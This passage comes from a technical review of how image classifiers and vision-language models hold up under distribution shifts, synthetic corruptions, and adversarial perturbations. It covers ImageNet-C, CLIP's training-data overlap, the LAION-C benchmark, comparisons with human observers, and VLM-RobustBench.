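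The choice of models affects the results in the same direction. Laugros and colleagues used 21 models, including an ordinary counterpart for every treated network, whereas Taori and colleagues left ordinary networks out of their correlation. Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that drops are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy. They say their models meet this condition, but that is hard to accept when the set ranges from ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 with extra pretraining.

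The high correlations are still useful for choosing among trained classifiers, since one that loses little accuracy on ImageNet-C will probably lose little on ImageNet-V2, although clean accuracy might well have predicted the same thing. For a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method will help on natural shifts, the relevant figure is 0.24.

### Shifts in texture and shifts in content

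*The Many Faces of Robustness* explicitly disputes Taori and colleagues' conclusion. It tests robustness methods on ImageNet-C and on four new natural test sets. Two of these are ImageNet-R and the storefront photographs. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing in which the size, viewpoint, zoom or degree of occlusion changes. Since a clothing picture can have several labels, its score is mean average precision, where higher is better. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

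| Training | ImageNet-R, error | Storefronts in France, error | Clothing, average shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 56.7% | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 57.4% | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5% | 59.3% | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 55.4% | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 59.1% | 56.3 |

DeepAugment combined with AugMix lowered the ImageNet-R error further, to 53.2%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs, where this combination again had the lowest error. On the French storefronts, AugMix helped slightly and the other methods made performance worse. The clothing scores rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points, but the scores on unshifted clothing rose by somewhat more, so the gains don't show extra robustness.

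The proposed explanation is that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture. A toy or an embroidered picture has a different texture from the real object, and blur removes fine texture. Augmentations that distort texture during training make a network depend on it less. French shops differ from North American ones in their architecture, which these augmentations don't change.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* calls its results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That goes too far, because the gains carried over to only two of the four new test sets. Real blur is also an easy case, since ImageNet-C already includes four kinds of synthetic blur. But the measurements don't conflict with those of Taori and colleagues, who also found large gains on ImageNet-R. The two groups mostly disagree about which natural shifts are typical.

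### Networks fine-tuned for other tasks

Both groups relied heavily on ImageNet classifiers, which developers often fine-tune on their own images. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied this practice in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine designs and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. The datasets in each pair had the same classes but differed by a natural shift. They also measured each network's error under 17 synthetic corruptions and L2 attacks of two sizes.

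For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues checked how well each metric on the original data ranked the networks by error on the shifted data. Clean error was the best predictor. Corruption error and adversarial error also correlated with shifted error, so the team tested whether they added information beyond clean error. To adjust for clean error, the team correlated the other metrics with a measure much like effective robustness, fitted separately for each pair. Corruption error added only a little information, and adversarial error almost none.

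Error on a different naturally shifted dataset was a better predictor than clean error, and it kept much of its predictive value after the adjustment. For a developer with photographs from three hospitals, for example, it makes more sense to train on one, choose between models on another and save the last for the final test than to rely on programmed corruptions. Unlike corruptions, though, this requires labelled data from several sources.

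The averages hide differences between tasks. Corruption error was more informative for networks trained on sketches or simulations and tested on real photographs than for networks trained on photographs and tested on artificial images. Clean accuracy didn't always predict performance on the shifted data either. On some pairs, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy performed very differently, and on others they all failed.

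The result for attacks also covers only undefended networks. Wenzel and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with two kinds of data augmentation, but not with adversarial training. They tested whether small differences in vulnerability among these networks predict anything, but not what happens when a developer adds a real defence.

### Attacks on images that have already shifted

Li and colleagues tested whether 706 defended networks, 187 of them from earlier publications, still resist attack when the attacked images come from a shifted dataset. The shifted images came from the 15 usual corruption types and from four natural test sets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attacking every network on every set took about 60,000 evaluations, so they replaced AutoAttack with a method that is roughly 32 times faster and gives similar results.

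For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on the shifted images with an r-squared above 0.9, and plain accuracy predicted plain accuracy just as well. But on CIFAR-10, plain accuracy on the original images didn't predict robust accuracy on the shifted ones, or the reverse. The ranking of these networks changed much less when the images changed than when the metric did.

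Models can keep the same ranking under a shift and still lose much of their robustness. On CIFAR-10, shifted images lowered robust accuracy by 18 points on average, and by about 30 in fog or at low contrast. The WideResNet from the start of this section fell from 66.7% to 42.6%. On ImageNet, ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images came with only about one more point in fog.

Li and colleagues add that the most robust networks lose the most. Averaged over shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, the top network in their published CIFAR-10 comparison loses about 30 percentage points of robust accuracy and the bottom one about 18, but each loss is just over 40% of that network's robust accuracy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns, and the result for fog is much better evidence.

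Robustness carried over between attacks only when they were similar. Among networks trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 predicted robust accuracy at a larger budget or under the L2 norm well, with an r-squared above 0.7. For spatial distortions, the r-squared was close to zero. A network by Pang and colleagues ranked 70th at 8/255 but third on the combined score for shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, because it resisted the unfamiliar attacks unusually well. Another network, trained with HAT, fell from 22nd to 57th. Its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of nine.

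### Why noise and fog pull in opposite directions

Frequency content explains some of these failures. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves produce gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves produce sharp edges and fine grain. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so noise, which affects all frequencies equally, does the most relative damage to fine detail. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

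Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, argue that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both teach a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on low frequencies. This should help against noise and blur but hurt in fog. To test the idea, they also trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies from every image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities:

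| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Training on noise | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The filter is the most convincing part of the evidence because it produces the same pattern of gains and losses without attacks or noise. Lower clean accuracy can't explain the whole loss in fog, since adversarial training lowers accuracy by nine points on clean images and 17 in fog.

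Yin and colleagues also tested noise of a fixed size limited to certain frequencies. When the noise was at only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained on attacks or on Gaussian noise. Those two networks did far better than the ordinary one on high-frequency noise.

The explanation works less well for low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, though the explanation implies it should have risen. They suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not without the low frequencies that make up most of a photograph. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as harder to obtain, and adds that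 training against high-frequency ones considerably reduces clean accuracy.

Because of these opposite effects, whether adversarial training appears to help depends on the metric. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error, calculated from the same predictions, worsened from 100 to 108. (They used the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet.)

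The conflict comes mostly from fog and brightness. The ordinary network makes few errors on these corruptions, so each additional error raises the mean corruption error more. Adversarial training raises the error on bright images from 5.1% to 13.0%, which gives a corruption error of 255. It lowers the error on shot noise by nearly twice as many points, from 32.3% to 17.3%, but the corruption error only drops from 100 to 53. Without fog and brightness, the adversarially trained network would have a mean corruption error of about 84 and would beat the ordinary network on both metrics.

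The trade-off isn't inevitable. Yin and colleagues also tried AutoAugment, which mixes many image transformations. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains them. Accuracy rose on every corruption except pixelation, and mean corruption error fell to 64. The network still did worse than the ordinary one at some frequencies, so a benchmark that concentrated on those frequencies could rank the ordinary network higher.

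### Why resisting attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

Frequency says little about shifts such as ObjectNet, which puts familiar objects in unusual places. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, propose that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious cues such as the background. They begin with a linear model that predicts a number from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ under norm *p* can shift the prediction by at most

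$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}|\theta\cdot\delta|=\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

A simple case shows why using spurious cues can improve adversarial robustness. Suppose a model has one feature from the object and one from the background, and the two are always equal in the training data. Putting a weight of 1 on the object feature gives the same predictions as putting 0.5 on each feature. Under an L2 attack of size $\varepsilon$, the object-only model's prediction can move by $\varepsilon$, but the mixed model's can move by only $0.71\varepsilon$, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the mixed model, even though its predictions go wrong when the background stops matching the object.

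Under an L-infinity attack, the attacker can change both features by the full budget, so the prediction can move by $\varepsilon$ whether or not the model mixes them. Using the spurious feature helps only if it has a larger scale. If the background feature is three times as large as the object feature, the model can give it a weight of one third, and the attacker can then move the prediction by only $\varepsilon/3$. The theory therefore predicts that L2 training increases reliance on backgrounds, and that L-infinity training does so only in some cases.

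Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for the L2 norm and ten for L-infinity. One test measures the gap between accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and accuracy on the same objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the L2 models had larger gaps than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the L-infinity models did. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random, about twice as much as the ordinary ResNet-50 (9.7%). On a second dataset, with birds pasted onto land or water, all ten L2 models and six of the L-infinity models had larger gaps than their ordinary counterparts.

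They also report that the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy is roughly constant, while the ratio for ObjectNet is lower in adversarially trained models. They attribute the difference to backgrounds, which corruptions leave in place. This evidence is weaker because a less accurate model can have a lower ratio without being less robust than its clean accuracy would predict. For example, if a shift halves the odds of a correct prediction, a model with 80% clean accuracy keeps 83% of that accuracy, while one with 60% keeps only 71%. ObjectNet also changes the object's viewpoint and rotation. The pasted backgrounds isolate the cause much better, and they support the theory well for L2 training but only weakly for L-infinity training.

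### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy and robust accuracy both ignore how confident a classifier is in its answers. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts $n$ predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

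$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

Croce and colleagues measured this error on clean CIFAR-10 images for the L-infinity models in RobustBench's collection. It averaged 21% for the robust models and reached 70% for one of them, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident. An error of 70% could mean, for instance, that a network is right 85% of the time but has an average confidence of 15%, barely above the 10% it would have if it gave all ten classes equal probability.

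Much of this is easy to repair. *Temperature rescaling* divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which changes its confidence but not its answers. Rescaling greatly reduced the gap between robust and ordinary models but didn't close it. Before rescaling, models trained against L2 attacks could be better calibrated than the ordinary network, but afterward that advantage disappeared.

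A classifier should also have low confidence on images that belong to none of its known classes, so that they can be recognised. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers, textures and the objects of CIFAR-100. L-infinity training generally made such images harder to detect, while L2-trained models detected them about as well as ordinary ones.

An improvement in calibration on clean images may not hold when the data change. Of the metrics Wenzel and colleagues compared, calibration was the one whose value on the original data least predicted its value on shifted data. Calibration on corrupted images was a noticeably better predictor. This was one of the few cases in their study where synthetic corruptions gave information about natural shifts that clean images didn't.

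## When training data already contains the shift

JPEG damage is a distribution shift for a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but it may not be one for a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them already compressed or blurred. Researchers call test data *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike anything in the training data, so the same test set can be OOD for one model but not for another.

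Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched two training sets for near duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings. ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 0.04% of the drawings, while LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, contained near duplicates of 3.1%. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated drawings correctly, compared with 35% of those with no similar counterpart. The similar images may not have caused the higher accuracy, since a typical drawing of a dog is probably both easier to recognise and more common online.

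### Removing the closest matches

To test the cause directly, they retrained CLIP without the similar images. They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by comparing CLIP's internal descriptions of them. For each test image $t$, they removed every LAION image $x$ that was closer to it than any ImageNet training image $z$:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

After this step, LAION was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet was. The starting data was about 200 million deduplicated LAION images plus ImageNet's training images.

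The rule removed 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. ImageNet-trained models with the same clean accuracy would get about 14% of the sketches right, so most of CLIP's advantage remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar training images aren't the main reason for CLIP's performance.

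For a sketch of a dog, however, the rule removed only similar sketches of dogs. It left sketches of cats and chairs, from which CLIP could still learn what drawings look like.

### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers tested that possibility a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024). They set out to remove every *rendition*, meaning sketches, paintings, graphics and other images with flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision on validation images. This produced LAION-Natural (about 57 million photographs) and LAION-Rendition (about 16 million renditions). The classifiers also showed that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned training set from the 2023 study.

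They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. These are average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The random sample also contains collages and other mixed images that LAION-Natural lacks, but their absence can't be the main cause of the drop, because adding back only clear renditions restored the accuracy (third row).

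LAION-Natural probably still contained some renditions. Even at 98% precision, about a million of its images would not be clear photographs, so 17.8% may still be too high. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, accuracy on most rendition test sets stayed around 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger collections, which is plausible, but those collections would be much larger than any they trained on.

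The two studies are compatible. Removing the closest matches hurts performance only a little because models can still learn the style from the remaining renditions, while removing the style hurts it a lot. The result doesn't extend to every natural shift. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Some learning also carries over between styles. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that training on several other styles improves accuracy on a left-out one, compared with training on mostly photographs.

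### Saturation of ImageNet-C

The same problem affects synthetic corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They also found that recent large models average near or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with little decline as severity rises. In *SwordBench*, only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across the networks tested.

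A benchmark is *saturated* when good models score so similarly that it no longer separates them. ImageNet-C isn't completely saturated. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its image model, trained without labels, scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better), against 30.0 for SigLIP 2, a strong competitor. The harder problem is interpreting such a gap, because one model may generalise better, or its training data may simply have contained more noisy and blurred pictures, and the scores alone can't show which.

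### The design of LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures with a similar average colour replace its tiles |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate |
| Vertical Lines | Short line segments in the local colours replace the picture |
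| Geometric Shapes | Between 150 and 1,000 overlapping shapes cover it |
| Stickers | Between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Squares in a 14-by-14 grid become alternately lighter and darker |

Each distortion has five intensities, which Li and colleagues tuned to range from almost no difficulty to a level where either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, but the task has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, because people can't choose quickly among 1,000. With 273 photographs per class, the benchmark has 131,040 distorted images.

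Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it. They also tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000 images. Guessing would give 6.25%. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, Gemini 50.2% and GPT-4o 54.1%. The best model, a very large vision transformer called EVA-G, reached 67.5%.

LAION-C spreads scores out more than older benchmarks do. For nine models pretrained on LAION, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other OOD test sets. Much of this spread may come from differences between intensity levels, because they included all five. In their main results, the overall LAION-C scores of four LAION-pretrained models have a standard deviation of only about ten points.

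LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models in a similar order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66, so they order roughly one pair of models in six differently.

### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is a search of LAION for similar images. It is convincing about ImageNet-C, because it found blurred photographs in LAION. The search is much weaker evidence about LAION-C, because failing to find an image among hundreds of millions does little to show that it is absent. The web certainly has photo mosaics and glitch art, and the code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch art.

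They also take models' much lower scores on LAION-C, when both benchmarks use the same 16 classes, as a sign that it is more OOD. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. A photograph taken in complete darkness is impossible to classify however many dark photographs a model has seen. At the highest intensity, LAION-C's Stickers distortion covers 92% of the object on average, and its Geometric Shapes distortion covers 93%.

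*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, for which both benchmarks should be unfamiliar. It scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, but only 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle intensity. LAION-C is much harder even for a model that had no web data to help it on ImageNet-C. Adapting the model to the test images raised its LAION-C accuracy to 26.3% at best, and one adaptation method, TENT, lowered it to 0.84% despite having helped on ImageNet-C.

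The third argument compares features. Li and colleagues used a CLIP-trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between collections. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of two collections, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary, the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

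The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the best of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on classifier accuracy. Part of each distance must come from the subjects of the photographs, which differ from those in LAION even before distortion, so the difference between the two distances is more informative than either number.

However, FID compares whole collections, so LAION could be far from LAION-C on average and still contain thousands of close matches for some LAION-C images. Mintun and colleagues found that networks can learn a corruption from rare training examples. A more direct test would be to find the nearest LAION image to each distorted one, similar to the search in the 2023 CLIP study. The current evidence supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, but it doesn't establish that they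 have never seen anything like it.

### Whether the images are still solvable

To check that the distorted images still contain enough information for a correct answer, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. These are its accuracies on LAION-C, averaged over intensities except in the last column:

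| Distortion | Before | After | After, highest intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

The gains show that most of the images still contain enough information to identify the class. Stickers at the highest intensity are the exception, since even a network trained on that distortion gets only 14.3% right. Better fine-tuning might raise this figure, but until someone shows that it can, failures at that level are poor evidence of a lack of robustness.

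Two of the starting figures are doubtful. Li and colleagues' breakdown by intensity implies that the network began at about 12% on Geometric Shapes, where the table gives 64.4%, and about 45% on Stickers, where the table gives 24.6%. It also implies about 61% on Stickers after fine-tuning. The conclusion that the images are mostly solvable doesn't depend on the starting figures, but the size of the gain on these two distortions does.

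An image can also be solvable when its object is unrecognisable, because fine-tuning can teach a network to use anything that predicts the class, such as a strip of water that suggests a boat. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned network relies on such cues, and they present the experiment only as a check on the images, not as a way to make models robust.

### Comparing models with people

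Human answers provide another check. An earlier benchmark, designed for ImageNet-trained models, includes 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 datasets, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). For LAION-C, 19 students gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to pick one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they wouldn't learn the test ones in advance.

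| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best models score close to the best people on the first three distortions and far higher on the other three. Even without Geometric Shapes and Stickers, whose figures are inconsistent, they match or beat the best people on most of the benchmark. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people had easily outperformed models on distorted images a few years earlier.

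The comparison somewhat favours the models. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six people, while the best model comes from a much larger group. The time limit may also have hurt people more on images that take a while to recognise. Neither point is likely to explain a 35-point lead on Luminance Checkerboard.

It is less clear that the models are better at recognising objects. Li and colleagues think some of them classify heavily covered images from the bits of background still visible. If so, relying on the background improves scores on Stickers, although ObjectNet was built to penalise it.

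The pattern of errors supports the idea that people and models use different cues. Li and colleagues measured it with *error consistency*:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree in this sense on 52% of images by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they agree on 64%, $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. Perfect agreement would give 1. Between people and models on LAION-C, $\kappa$ was at most about 0.45, similar to the values for older models on older test sets.

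Human accuracy can also replace training data as the reference point. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that nobody can list a person's "training data", so the usual definition of OOD makes no sense for people. They instead score a distortion by how far it lowers human accuracy, using

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

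where $\bar l$ is the average logit of people's accuracy and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is its standard deviation on undistorted images. They applied this to the 65 distortion conditions of the earlier human benchmark and sorted them into four groups. In the most extreme group, people were at chance, and Xu and colleagues suggest that those conditions may be of less interest.

This scale doesn't change when developers collect more training data, and it gives benchmark designers a sensible way to match the strength of different distortions. But it measures how hard an image is for people, not how new it is to a model. A clear pencil sketch was new to ImageNet-trained networks even though people find it easy, and very blurred photographs, which are hard for people, may be familiar to CLIP.

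### Realistic or unfamiliar

LAION-C tests models on distortions that no camera would produce, such as a thousand geometric shapes covering a photograph. This is an obvious objection to the benchmark, and Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial. They argue that LAION has probably already exposed models to every realistic corruption, so only artificial ones can test how a model copes with something unexpected. The distortions stand in for future problems that nobody can list yet.

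That reply is reasonable for researchers who want to know whether models generalise beyond their training data. It would be stronger with evidence that LAION-C scores predict accuracy on the unforeseen real inputs models receive after release. Robustness to one realistic shift often doesn't carry over to another, so success on mosaics and checkerboards may not help with, say, a new type of camera fault. Six distortions are also a very small sample of the shifts that developers might fail to foresee.

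Tests on familiar corruptions are still useful to someone deploying a model, because errors on blurred images matter whether or not the training data contained blur. These tests can also help predict failures in real use. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested this on 44 classifiers, including models trained on images and text. They recorded each classifier's confidence in the right answer for every image under nine synthetic corruptions at two severities. They then used these results to choose which images to test physically, by photographing them on a screen or as prints.

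The 20% of images with the lowest average confidence under corruption accounted for 67% of the failures in physical tests under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the clean version accounted for 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would account for about 20%. Confidence under corruption is therefore useful for predicting which images will fail, though only moderately better than clean confidence. The experiment doesn't test whether the corruptions can identify the best model.

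Another weakness of unfamiliar tests is that they may become familiar. LAION-C is public, so later training sets can include its images and others like them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis, since their fine-tuning experiment shows how much such training can raise scores.

Outsiders can't check whether a test is new to a model whose training data is private. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, reports that GPT-4o scores 86.7% on its in-distribution images and 74.9% and 58.9% on its two OOD sets. The OOD sets are harder for GPT-4o, but because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on similar images.

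## Benchmarks for vision-language and language models

A *vision-language model*, such as GPT-4o, takes an image and text as input and answers in words. An ImageNet classifier always has the same task, so a benchmark designer only has to change the image. A vision-language model gets a different question with each image, so a benchmark can shift the image, the question or both.

Whether a change preserves the correct answer also depends on the question. Inverting a photograph's colours doesn't change the answer to "How many dogs are there?" but does change the answer to "What colour is the car?" *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for scientific images, includes centre crops, which can cut off the axis label that a question asks about.

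Private training data also remains a problem, because researchers usually can't tell whether a change that lowers a model's accuracy was new to the model, as with GPT-4o and Gemini on LAION-C.

### Changing the image and the question together

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) combined five kinds of image damage, such as blur and JPEG compression, with five kinds of change to the question's spelling, spacing or capitals. Each kind had four strengths, so each of the 1,500 questions had 20 damaged images, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. The study tested BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, all fairly small models with publicly available weights.

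Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Under combinations of these changes, 0.5% of its answers to these questions were wrong, but 28.7% of the questions had at least one wrong answer. In one case, neither slight blur nor replacing some letters with similar-looking characters changed the answer "Black", but both together changed it to "Brown".

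The two percentages are average-case and worst-case scores for the same answers. If errors were spread randomly over 400 combinations, an error rate of 0.5% would affect about 87% of the questions. The real share is much lower because the errors cluster, with about seven failing combinations per affected question.

Testing only the strongest changes can miss failures that occur under weaker ones. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL also got right under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, it got 14.1% wrong under a weaker combination.

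### Eleven models and 133 image changes

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) changes only the image. It uses 42 types of change at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, such as flips, for a total of 133 settings. It tests 11 models from four families: five versions of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and Gemma 3 12B. All have downloadable weights and at most about 30 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models. The main comparisons leave out two Qwen3-VL versions that reason at length before answering.

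The questions are multiple-choice. Saxena and colleagues took 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions in 30 subjects with ten options each. These are the average losses of the three main Qwen3-VL models on MMBench, in percentage points:

| Change | Low severity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
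| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

High-severity upsampling lowered every model's MMBench score more than any other change did, by 33.9 points for one model. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models are fragile because they process images in small patches, which resampling and distortion disrupt. Enlarging an image doesn't by itself remove anything from it, so the drop may depend largely on how each model's software shrinks or crops the image afterwards.

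Turning images upside down lowered the nine models' scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring left to right by 6.9. The benchmark keeps the original answers, although mirroring reverses the correct answer to a question about left and right. Some answers it marks wrong may therefore correctly describe the altered image.

Higher severity did not reliably cause larger drops in score. Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' scores most at its lowest severity, by more than 20 times as many points as the strongest JPEG compression did. One possible reason is that glass blur both scrambles and smooths nearby pixels. The severity setting controls the smoothing, and more smoothing may hide the scrambling.

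Saxena and colleagues also checked how often a change did less damage at a higher severity than at the level below. This happened at least once in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, compared with about 83% expected if severity were unrelated to harm. So severity helps predict harm within one kind of change, especially on MMBench, but two different changes at the same level can do very different amounts of damage. On MMMU-Pro, many losses were so small that one or two questions could reverse the order.

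### Questions that don't need the picture

A model that ignored the image completely would score the same under all 133 settings and appear perfectly robust. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model without the images. They call the difference *visual gain*, and they divide each loss of accuracy by it to get the *relative corruption error* (RCE):

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%$$

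An RCE of 100% means that the damaged image is no more useful than no image at all. (Despite its name, this metric is unrelated to ImageNet-C's relative corruption error.)

Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the models had far less of it to lose on MMMU-Pro. Their largest losses ranged from 5.6 to 14.5 points there, compared with 26.3 to 33.9 on MMBench. The smaller losses therefore don't mean that the models see better when answering professional questions.

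The same problem affects comparisons between models. These are some of the MMMU-Pro results, with the average loss calculated from the mean RCE and the visual gain:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Without image | Average loss | Mean RCE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 24.4% | −0.5 points | −6.8% | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7% | 23.7% | 2.1 points | 12.1% | 89.0 |
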